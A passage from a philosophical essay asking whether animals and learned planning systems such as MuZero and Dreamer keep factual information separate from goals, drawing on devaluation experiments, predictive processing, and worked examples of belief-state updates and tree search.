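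Carruthers fairly answers that a desire may influence a belief without being part of it, just as a stove can distort a nearby thermometer's reading of the room without being part of the thermometer. The minimal account can accept this answer because it requires only that an informational state *can* stay the same while goals change. Starzak and Newen's work is then useful for suggesting what to measure, which is how much the information shifts when goals change and over what range of goals it stays the same. Only this part of the dispute applies to machines. Engineers can easily give a program separate stores for facts and goals, and how gradually animals acquired theirs has no bearing on whether the program has them.

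### Whether selection also yields desires

A purely informational state needs another state to supply the motivation. Sterelny argued that misleading environments can select for belief-like states, but he denied that the argument also applies to desires. In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett (2015) sets out Sterelny's reasons and disputes them.

Sterelny's main reason is that selection should make an animal's internal signals of need clear and trustworthy. All the parts of its body depend on the same reproductive success, so none of them gains by deceiving the animal. An animal that feels thirst when it lacks water can act on the thirst, and when thirst and hunger conflict, a built-in ranking of drives can usually settle which comes first. Sterelny thought that only hominids and perhaps a few other species have preferences proper, by which he meant motivation based on representing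 goals in the outside world and working out how to achieve them. He doubted that the preferences we ascribe to people match, even roughly, the states that control what they do.

Spurrett replies that a body can be hard to read without being hostile. Artificial sweeteners trigger receptors whose function is to respond to digestible sugars. Cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about 8 to 1 on the human nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks and chin, and the lips have almost none. An animal like us therefore has to combine many uneven signals to tell whether it is cold. The same kind of problem leads animals to track a fact about the outside world by several cues.

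Even an animal that sensed its needs perfectly would still have to choose how to meet them. It can deal with cold by shivering, huddling with others or moving somewhere warmer. Meals differ in the time, energy and danger they involve, and most also supply water. A fixed ranking of drives can settle some of these choices, but it is brittle in the same ways as a fixed response to a cue, and other animals can exploit it. Spurrett concludes that selection may favour a more general sensitivity to reward, which lets an animal compare the returns from different actions.

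I think those replies succeed against Sterelny's claim about transparency. One could object that a long enough list of drives would serve the same purpose, but the list would have to grow with every new trade-off. Spurrett also argues that Sterelny was looking for the wrong thing. He takes the core of the everyday notion of desire to be motivational strength, meaning that an agent does whichever of two incompatible actions it wants more. On his view, preferences represent reward, or expected reward, rather than states of the outside world.

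This makes desires much easier to have, and perhaps too easy for present purposes. A model-free agent and the robot with its number for the orchard both compare the returns from their actions. Spurrett explains why animals should weigh returns, but not why they should keep those weights separate from factual information. In his paper, the separation appears only with means-end reasoning, which he describes as simulating an action's consequences and then evaluating them with the same sensitivity to reward. He agrees with Sterelny that few non-human animals do this.

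One advantage of separating information from motivation is that an agent has less to store. Suppose an animal knows ten places, each with one resource, and has five needs that vary in strength. It could store ten facts and keep track of five needs. To do as well with values that combine information and motivation, it would need fifty, one for each place under each need, and it would have none for a sixth need. Sterelny listed the ability to cope with new and changing needs among the benefits of preferences.

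The minimal account doesn't depend on how this argument is resolved. It requires motivational states only in a broad sense, and a drive such as thirst counts because it ranks options or pushes the animal to act. An animal with no motivation more complex than thirst, and a separate record of where the stream is, would meet this part of the account.

### The outcome devaluation test

Animal psychologists can test for the separation by changing how much an outcome is worth to an animal and observing what it does next. Christopher Adams and Tony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food pellet and received another type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave the rats an aversion to one of the two types by making them ill after they ate it. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing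 it no longer delivered anything. Rats with an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free ones.

By the last stage, no rat had received a pellet for pressing the lever since coming to find the pellets disgusting, so none could have learned by trial that pressing had become a bad idea. Each rat had to combine what it had learned about the lever with what it had learned separately about the food. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press describe the model of goal-directed action that Dickinson went on to develop with Bernard Balleine. In this model, an association between an action and its outcome works as a belief, and an association between the outcome and its value works as an incentive.

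A small numerical example shows the difference this division makes between a planner and a model-free agent. Going left yields food with probability 0.9, and going right yields water with probability 0.8. Food is worth 1 and water 0.5.

Left: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Right: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Both a planner and a well-trained model-free agent go left. Now food becomes worthless, and both agents are in a position to register this, say because each has just eaten until it was full. The planner has kept its probabilities apart from its values, so it recalculates:

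Left: 0.9 × 0 = 0

Right: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

It goes right on its very next choice. The model-free agent has only the stored values 0.9 and 0.4, and neither has a part marked "food". It must go left, get nothing of value, and adjust. A common rule for adjusting is

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each visit to the left leaves nine tenths of the stored value:

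| Unrewarding left choices | Stored value of left | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | left |
| 1 | 0.810 | left |
| 4 | 0.590 | left |
| 7 | 0.430 | left |
| 8 | 0.387 | right |

So, if the agent always takes the option with the higher value, it must make eight unrewarding choices before the value of going left falls below 0.4. The number depends on the learning rate, and with a rate of 0.5, two would be enough. But even with a learning rate of 1, the agent would have to go left once to learn that doing so is no longer rewarding. This is why experimenters care about behaviour *before* any new experience of the action and its devalued result.

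A model-free agent might pass the test without any separate information about where the food is. If it has trained both hungry and full, and has stored one set of values for each condition, it will switch at once when full. To rule this out, the experimenter must use a change in value that the agent has not practised with, as when a familiar food suddenly makes a rat ill. The same precaution applies to an artificial agent trained on many goals.

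Failure is also hard to interpret. Spurrett mentions Dickinson's distinction between habitual agents and "intentional" agents, which are sensitive to an action's value and its causal connection with what follows. But a single animal may do some things out of habit and others for their results. Mara might reach for the fridge door out of habit even though she knows she finished the milk. Similarly, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have the relevant information but not be using it.

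The test also bears on Papineau's suggestion that a rat's information about its lever may be no more than a tendency to press when hungry. The rats with an aversion to the lever's pellets pressed less even though they were still hungry, so the tendency can't be quite that simple. It could still be a tendency to press when wanting *those pellets*. Such a tendency would be separate from motivation, because it stays in place while the wanting comes and goes, but it would guide only pressing. The orchard number, in contrast, guides many actions but can't survive a change of goal. An agent needs to pass tests for decoupling from motivation and from any particular action, and devaluation tests only the first.

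### Why choices under fixed goals hide the separation

Without a change of goal, observers cannot find the separation by watching an agent choose, however long they watch. The reason is arithmetical. The expected utility of an action is a sum with one term for each way the world might be, and each term is a probability multiplied by a utility, which is a number for how good the result would be:

EU(action) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂

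If we multiply p₁ by a positive number and divide u₁ by the same number, the first term doesn't change. If we do this for every state of the world and every action, none of the expected utilities change.

Suppose Mara's robot can look for milk in the fridge or in the cellar, and looking in the wrong place is worth nothing. Here are two descriptions of the robot:

| | Probability: fridge | Probability: cellar | Worth of finding it in the fridge | Worth of finding it in the cellar |
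|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Description B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

On description A, going to the fridge has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and going to the cellar has 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Description B gives the same values, as 0.5 × 1.6 and 0.5 × 1.2, so the robot goes to the fridge either way. According to A, the robot is fairly sure that the milk is in the fridge but would much prefer to find it in the cellar, while according to B, it thinks the two places are equally likely and would slightly prefer the fridge. A third robot that stored only the numbers 0.8 and 0.6, without any probabilities or utilities, would make the same choices.

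I chose factors of 0.625 for the fridge and 2.5 for the cellar so that the new probabilities add up to 1. With other factors, one has to divide the new probabilities by their total, which scales every expected utility equally and doesn't change the ranking.

Description B may look contrived once the robot has more options. Suppose it can order milk from a shop, and on description A this is worth 0.7 wherever the other milk is. On description B, the delivery must then be worth 1.12 if there is milk in the fridge and 0.28 if there is milk in the cellar, which is four times as much in one case as in the other for no obvious reason. We can reject B if we assume that the value of a delivery doesn't depend on where the other milk is, but this is an assumption about what the robot values, and we didn't get it from the robot's choices.

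McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, make the same general point that an observer can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour only by knowing its beliefs, and vice versa. They also prove that any deterministic pattern of behaviour is the only best one for some combination of goal and environment. The behaviour of a thermostat, or of any other system, is therefore always consistent with the claim that it "believes" it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. They suspect that such a description would rarely be useful.

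An observer can separate a robot's information from its motivation by using a goal that the observer knows and can change. Suppose the engineers set the value of fridge milk at 1 and raise the value of cellar milk step by step from 0. They can work out the robot's odds from the value at which it switches to the cellar. A robot that gives the fridge a probability of 0.8 and the cellar 0.2 will switch when cellar milk is worth more than 4, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8. A robot that gives each place a probability of 0.5 will switch when cellar milk is worth more than 1.

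Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a version in which the goal is known and stays fixed. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. The experimenter varies the probability of that condition, and the point at which the agent switches treatments reveals its estimates of their effects. Levine then describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that generalizes this method. If the utility is known and the agent chooses nearly optimally under each of a wide family of interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the parts of its environment relevant to the utility. Levine notes that the theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents that model.

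Engineers write down the reward a machine is trained on, but this doesn't necessarily make machines easier subjects than rats here. Levine cautions that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal, especially when its circumstances differ from those of training. An experimenter who treats the training reward as the agent's utility may therefore attribute the wrong beliefs to it, even after solving the equation correctly.

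### Goals described as predictions

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that separating information from motivation is a mistake. In predictive processing theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. The combined process is called active inference. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry, and so expects itself to press. Proponents call the result a "desert landscape", in which goals, drives and desires are all predictions.

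If they are right, one kind of state plays the roles of both belief and desire, and no state in the brain is purely informational. We would then have to drop the criterion that beliefs be purely informational or conclude that nobody has beliefs.

Critics ask why a creature that only wants its predictions to come true doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual answer is that creatures have optimistic expectations that resist revision, such as the expectation of a full stomach. In a dark room that expectation soon proves false, and the creature can make it true only by leaving to eat.

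In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum report an objection to this answer from Colin Klein that is in effect a devaluation test. Suppose an agent drinks because it predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To produce action, the prediction must resist evidence, since otherwise the agent could respond to a long thirst by concluding that it doesn't drink after all. But when the agent learns that the water is contaminated, it must abandon the prediction at once. The prediction could include an exception for contamination, but it would also need one for every other way in which water might become undesirable. An agent with separate desires stops wanting the water and still knows where it is.

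Yon and colleagues argue that a single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. To get around this, predictive theorists propose that the brain gives less weight to sensory evidence while the prediction drives the movement. But people adjust a reach in progress when something disturbs it, which is hard to explain if they are ignoring where the hand is. Yon and colleagues add that drug users may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. They also note that on these theories any plausible biological system, including a birch tree, behaves as though it had a predictive model of its surroundings. That description therefore doesn't help distinguish systems that have beliefs from those that don't.

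Andy Clark, a leading proponent of predictive processing, replies that desires are predictions about what the agent would observe if it acted, and that how strongly they motivate the agent depends on how much weight the brain gives them. This may well be a good account of how a movement starts. But the weighting now has the whole role that desire used to have, and we still need to explain why the weight on drinking falls when the water goes bad.

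Junker and colleagues argue that the field has split in two. The theories described so far rely on optimistic expectations, while in newer models the agent compares possible courses of action by how much each would reduce its uncertainty and how close each would bring it to "preferred outcomes". In standard versions, the agent stores what it has learned about its surroundings in two tables. Table A holds what it will observe in each situation, and table B holds which situation follows from which action. The preferred outcomes are in a separate table, C. Junker and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world that turns out to be entirely blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. They call such an agent Humean, after David Hume, because its beliefs and desires are distinct and only the desires motivate it.

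Defenders of the desert landscape can point out that table C is also a probability distribution, and that the literature calls it a prior belief. The mathematics shows how little follows from that. Levine explains that one can turn any bounded utility over observations into a probability distribution, and that the utility of an observation is then, up to a constant, the logarithm of its probability in the goal distribution. Suppose the goal distribution gives 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. The utilities are the natural logarithms of these numbers, about −0.11 and −2.30. Suppose also that the agent forecasts a 0.7 chance of being cold if it stays as it is and a 0.2 chance if it puts on a coat. Leaving aside the value of new information, the expected utilities are:

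No coat: 0.3 × (−0.11) + 0.7 × (−2.30) = −1.64

Coat: 0.8 × (−0.11) + 0.2 × (−2.30) = −0.55

Suppose an agent puts on a coat because it forecasts a cold day and its goal is to be warm. Its calculation uses two distributions over the same outcomes, a forecast and a goal distribution. If the day turns out warm, the forecast was wrong and the agent should revise it, but being cold would not make the goal distribution wrong. Both can be called beliefs in the technical sense of the word, but the forecast predicts outcomes while the goal distribution specifies which ones the agent seeks, and the agent can change one without changing the other.

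An agent that stores its preferences in a separate table may still fail to separate information from motivation, depending on how it learns. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations by Noor Sajid and colleagues in which agents acquire preferences by counting what they observe, and come to prefer whatever they have observed most often. In an environment with more obstacles than goals, the agents learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare them to a visitor to a village restaurant who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that he likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of his life. They think such an agent loses the benefit of a separate table because the same evidence shapes both its preferences and its expectations.

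That is a serious defect in an account of desire, but I doubt it is as serious for belief. The minimal account requires only that the visitor's knowledge of the menu be independent of his preferences, and it can be, even though his preferences depend on what he has observed. If a cook could make him stop wanting spaghetti and he still knew which dish on the menu it was, he would meet this requirement.

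## How learned planning systems store and use information

The example planners so far had only a few numbers, such as 0.9 for food on the left, and it was clear which stood for facts and which for values. A real planner that learns from images has millions of unlabelled numbers. Applying the criteria to such a system first requires knowing what its parts do and when they do it.

### The belief state and its update

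A robot in a large office building might be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives this example and explains how such a robot can keep track of its position. The paper treats the robot's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action.

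Their agent has a state estimator, which keeps the belief state up to date, and a policy, which chooses an action on the basis of the belief state. After each action and observation, the estimator applies Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

- s is a state the world may have been in before the action, and s′ is a state it may be in afterwards.
- a is the action, and o is the observation that follows it.
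- b(s) is the old probability of s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of s′.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′.
- Σₛ means that one adds up the results for every possible s.
- Pr(o | a, b) is the overall probability of observing o after a, given the old belief state. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

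The sum over s is a prediction of where the action has led. Multiplying by O corrects this prediction using what the agent then observes.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three look exactly alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. Suppose that the agent is equally likely to start in any square except the goal, moves east twice, and doesn't see the goal either time:

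| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction after seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Prediction after moving east again | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Correction after seeing no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The first prediction puts a third of the probability on the goal, but an agent at the goal would have seen it. So the correction sets that third to 0 and divides the other probabilities by the remaining 0.667. By the end, the agent is probably in square 4, although it has only seen the same blank square.

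The functions T and O describe how the row of squares works in general and stay fixed, while the belief state describes where the agent is on this occasion and changes at every step. Rewards affect only how the policy compares actions, not how the belief state is updated.

A correctly computed belief state contains everything in past observations that bears on the present state of the world, so the agent does not need to keep a record of them. Storing only the most probable state would lose information about uncertainty that the agent needs. For example, a lost robot may do best to look for a landmark, but it can choose to do so only if it stores some measure of how uncertain its position is.

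Kaelbling and colleagues concede that, because the policy calculates expected rewards from the belief state, the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that the estimator uses a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are accurate and the expected reward is the true one. This isn't guaranteed for an agent that has to learn its model, because the model may be wrong.

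Agents that learn usually approximate the belief state, partly because of its size. A house with 20 doors, each open or shut, has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million, and a full table of T would need about a trillion entries for each action. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller say that computing or even representing a full belief state is intractable in large problems, but they cite work in which an approximation stays fairly close to the true belief state in many settings. An agent that learns from camera images also starts without T, O or a list of the possible states, so its engineers train a neural network to compress past observations and actions into an array of numbers that helps with prediction. This array serves as a belief state, but it need not contain a separate probability for each possible fact.

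### AlphaZero, which had the rules

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, played chess, shogi and Go, in which both players can see the whole board. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules. It used them to work out which position would follow from a sequence of moves, whether the game was over, and who had won.

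The learned part of AlphaZero is a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs a Monte-Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that have a high estimated value, a high probability from the network and few visits. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the value of every move along the path. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and then picked a move with a probability proportional to its number of visits.

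The program played against itself and adjusted the network to reduce the quantity

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, πₐ is its share of the search's visits, and pₐ is the probability the network assigned to it. The last term, scaled by c, discourages large network weights θ. Training makes the network's first guess resemble the outcome of a search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

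AlphaZero plans, but it isn't a learned planner in the sense used here, because hand-written rules supplied the consequences of each move. Its training produced estimates of which moves are good. Using these estimates, it lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, although it examined only about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

### One decision by MuZero

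MuZero plans with a learned model instead of the rules of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) applied it to Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. It played the Atari games from the images on the screen.

A decision in an Atari game begins when the representation function, h, turns the last 32 images and 32 actions into a hidden state, s⁰, which is an array of numbers. The input includes actions because an action in a video game may have no visible effect. For chess, h receives the last 100 positions, since a draw can depend on what happened many moves ago.

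The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state:

r¹, s¹ = g(s⁰, a¹)

MuZero can apply g again to s¹ and a second action, and so on, to follow a line of play without new images. The superscripts count these hypothetical steps. At each hidden state, the prediction function, f, outputs a value, which estimates the total reward still to come, and a probability for each action.

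Tree search combines the three functions. At each point in the tree, it follows the action with the highest score:

score = Q + P × √N ÷ (1 + n) × c

Q is the average value the search has found after that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the action's probability according to f, n is the number of times the search has tried the action from this point, and N is the number of times it has tried all actions from there. The multiplier c starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. The first term favours actions with high average values so far, while the second favours actions that have a high probability under f and that the search has tried only a few times.

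Suppose a version of MuZero controls Mara's robot, which can go to the kitchen or the cellar. The prediction function f gives the kitchen a prior probability of 0.7 and the cellar 0.3. After nine simulations, the search has tried the kitchen six times, with an average value of 0.5, and the cellar three times, with an average value of 0.6.

Kitchen: 0.5 + 0.7 × 3 ÷ 7 × 1.25 = 0.875

Cellar: 0.6 + 0.3 × 3 ÷ 4 × 1.25 = 0.881

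The cellar's score is slightly higher, so the next simulation follows that branch. At the end of the branch, g predicts one more hidden state, and f gives it a value of 0.2. Assuming no rewards along the way and no discount, the cellar's average value falls to (3 × 0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 4, or 0.5. Its score is now 0.737 and the kitchen's is 0.895, so the search returns to the kitchen.

MuZero used 50 simulations per decision in Atari games and 800 in board games. Suppose after 50 simulations the kitchen has 35 visits and the cellar has 15. MuZero raises each count to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and chooses at random in proportion to the results. At a temperature of 1, the robot goes to the kitchen with probability 0.7. At 0.25, the temperature MuZero used late in training on Atari games, the probability is about 0.97.

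MuZero removes illegal moves only at the first step of its search. At later steps it doesn't check whether moves are legal, but the network learns to give very little probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search also doesn't check whether a game is over, so it can continue past the end. In training, the network learns to keep predicting the same value from that point on.

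For each action, MuZero's dynamics function g returns a single next hidden state and no probabilities for alternatives. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events for future work and note that their method doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero's hidden state therefore summarizes the past in a way that is useful for prediction, but it lacks the explicit probabilities that a belief state in the strict sense has.

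### What MuZero learns to predict

To train MuZero, the engineers take a stretch of a stored game and apply h to the observations at its start. They then apply g five times, using the actions that MuZero took in that game, and compare the predictions at each step with three targets:

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward that the game gave at that step |
| Value | In board games, the final result; in Atari games, the next n rewards plus a later estimate from the search |
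| Action probabilities | The share of visits that the search gave each action |

In Atari games, the value target is

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where u₁ to uₙ are the rewards that MuZero received, γ is the discount, and ν is the search's estimate of the value after n steps. The engineers adjust all three functions together to reduce the total error.

MuZero's training targets do not include reconstructing the observation or matching the true state of the game. If a game shows a clock that never affects play or the score, MuZero's hidden state may include the time, but no target requires it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it predicts the right values, whether or not it matches the world in other ways. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He,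 Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how far MuZero's model is value-equivalent.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, and it outscored R2D2, the best earlier model-free system, in 42 of 57 Atari games. When Schrittwieser and colleagues retrained the network on Ms. Pacman with a model-free method and no search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

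### One training step in Dreamer

Dreamer, another family of agents, uses its world model differently. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the second Dreamer improved on the first by storing part of its internal state as categories instead of continuous quantities, and the third added changes that let one set of settings work across many kinds of task. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested this third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks.

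DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor that chooses actions. All three train at the same time on stored sequences of the agent's own experience. The world model is a recurrent state-space model, which carries a state forward from one step to the next. Suppose Mara's robot uses DreamerV3, and a stored sequence has reached the moment when the robot pulls the fridge door open.

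First, a network called the sequence model computes a new recurrent state, hₜ, from the previous state and the action of pulling the door. From hₜ alone, the dynamics predictor gives probabilities for a code, zₜ, which stands for what the robot is about to observe. At this point, the model has not yet used the camera image, xₜ. An encoder then takes both hₜ and the image and gives corrected probabilities for the code. In symbols:

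Carrying forward: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Prediction before the observation: p(zₜ | hₜ)

Correction after the observation: q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The model's state consists of hₜ and a code drawn from the corrected probabilities. Other parts of the model use this state to reconstruct the camera image and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.

Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses:

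loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the actual image, reward or continuation. The other two losses both measure the gap between the prediction and the correction:

gap = Σ q × ln(q ÷ p)

The sum covers the possible codes. Suppose that there are only two, and that code 1 goes with a carton in view. (In a real system, nobody assigns meanings to the codes.) Before the observation, the dynamics predictor gives code 1 a probability of 0.1. The image shows a carton, and the encoder raises the probability to 0.98. The gap is

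0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.1) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.9) = 2.16

The dynamics loss uses this gap to adjust the sequence model and the dynamics predictor so that later predictions are closer to the encoder's output. The representation loss uses it to adjust the encoder so that its codes become easier to predict. This shifts the record of the robot's observations slightly towards the model's predictions, but the representation loss has only a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight, and the encoder must still keep enough detail for the model to reconstruct the image. Neither loss has any effect when the gap is below 1. The gap would have been 0.05, for example, if the dynamics predictor had given code 1 a probability of 0.9.

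A Bayesian update also makes a prediction and then corrects it. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors in such models' uncertainty estimates, describes the recurrent state-space model as representing a belief state. But DreamerV3 doesn't calculate its correction from a known T and O. Its encoder learns to combine the model's prediction with the image, and may do so badly in situations unlike those it trained on.

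In the second half of the training step, the actor and the critic learn from what researchers call imagined sequences. The world model starts from a state in the stored experience, and the actor chooses an action. The sequence model and the dynamics predictor then predict the next state, with no camera image to correct the prediction, and the reward predictor supplies a reward. This process repeats over a prediction horizon of 16 steps.

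With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 per step, a reward 16 steps away still counts for about 95 per cent of its full value, so much of what matters may lie beyond the end of an imagined sequence. The critic fills the gap by estimating the reward to come from each state. Training combines these estimates with the predicted rewards by working backwards from the last step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

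Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's estimate, and cₜ is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to the rest of the imagined sequence rather than to the critic's estimate. If an action leads to a return of 0.8 where the critic estimated 0.6, training makes the actor more likely to choose that action in similar states. A small bonus for varied actions keeps the actor from settling on one action too early.

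The actor and critic never use reconstructed images, but researchers can produce them to see what the model has learned. In one demonstration, DreamerV3 received five images from a maze and a list of actions, and predicted the next 45 images. Reconstruction also matters in training. Hafner and colleagues ran tests on 14 tasks, letting only rewards and values shape the model's internal states in one test and only reconstruction in the other, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction. However, *MuDreamer* describes a version that learns without it.

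### Planning while acting and imagining during training

When DreamerV3 acts, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". The encoder and sequence model still run at every step to keep the actor's state up to date, but the world model doesn't predict the results of different possible actions before the agent picks one. Any comparison of imagined futures happened earlier, during training. In front of the fridge, MuZero would use g to try out several continuations before moving, whereas DreamerV3 would go directly from its current state to an action.

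New information reaches behaviour by different routes in the two designs. Seeing that the door is open can change the robot's next action in either system, since both update their internal state from the image. Suppose instead that further training changes the world model so that it predicts the door will jam. MuZero can use this prediction in its next search, though f will still give the old probabilities and values until it has also trained on the change. DreamerV3's actor must first train on imagined sequences in which the door jams, unless the world model's training also changes the internal states in a way that alters the actor's behaviour.

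MuZero depends on search while acting more in some games than in others. In Go, its play kept improving as its search time was raised to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In Atari games, the improvement was much smaller and stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following f's action probabilities without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training these probabilities already incorporated the benefits of search. So even though MuZero can look ahead, a given action may not have resulted from doing so.

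MuZero can also plan without acting. A version called MuZero Reanalyze runs new searches on old games, using the latest network, and trains on the results. Conversely, engineers could use a Dreamer world model to search before each action, although the standard agent doesn't do this.

### World models in 2025 and 2026

Without human examples, DreamerV3 can learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a video game with a large, randomly generated world. Collecting diamonds takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. All the agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond. But *TransDreamerV3* (2025) says that DreamerV3 succeeds only occasionally, suggests that its recurrent model may lack long-term memory, and adds a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

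*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which also has a transformer at its core and was trained entirely on recordings of people playing Minecraft. The model first learns to compress video frames and to predict later frames from earlier frames and actions. It then receives added inputs that specify a task, and learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for that task. The last phase of training usually leaves the transformer fixed and improves only the policy and the value estimates, using imagined sequences. After training, the policy acts without search, as in DreamerV3.

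Information flows from the rest of the model's state to the parts of the network that receive the task, but not back. The current task can therefore affect the model's predictions only through the actions the policy chooses. Without this barrier, the model might learn to predict diamonds because the task was to find diamonds. For a similar reason, the engineers trained the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, since a selection rich in successes would have made the predictions too optimistic.

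Hafner and colleagues tested the model's predictions directly by having a person play inside it, with each image generated in response to the mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 inside Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. Oasis often added large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. A model that does this may have learned what players tend to build without learning what placing one block does.

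Dreamer 4 learned most of what it stores about the game from video alone. The engineers trained one version on all 2,541 hours of recordings but included the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two standard measures of image accuracy, this version achieved 85 and 100 per cent of the improvement that came from including all the actions. Another version had actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. On the same measures, it still achieved 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement in two very different-looking regions that it had seen only in videos without actions.

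Dreamer 4's transformer keeps only the last 9.6 seconds of play in memory, and items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or change. The agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of hour-long episodes but diamonds in only 0.7 per cent. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings.

Recurrent state-space models, the older design, are still in use. Berger and colleagues describe them as widely used and computationally efficient, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) presents DreamerV3 as representative of its kind.

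### Where each system keeps its information

The table below has separate columns for information about the current situation and information about the effects of actions. MuZero's dynamics function appears under both information and value because it predicts the next hidden state and the reward together.

| System | Stores the current situation | Stores what actions lead to | Carries value | Selects actions |
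|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief-state agent | Belief state b | Functions T and O, given in advance | Reward function and the values computed from it | Policy that maps belief states to actions |
| AlphaZero | Exact board position | Hand-written rules | Network's estimate of the result | Tree search |
| MuZero | Hidden state produced by h | Dynamics function g | Rewards from g and values from f | Tree search, guided by f's action probabilities |
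| DreamerV3 | Recurrent state h and code z | Sequence model and dynamics predictor | Reward predictor and critic | Actor, without search |
| Dreamer 4 | Compressed frames from the last 9.6 seconds | Transformer trained on video and actions | Reward and value outputs for each task | Policy output, without search |

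## Whether a learned planner's information is separate from its rewards

DreamerV3 has one part that predicts what happens next and another that predicts rewards, while MuZero's dynamics function predicts both. This difference seems a poor reason to conclude that only Dreamer's information is decoupled from motivation. Engineers could split MuZero's function into two networks without changing the information in its hidden states, and it would be odd if that gave the system beliefs it had previously lacked.

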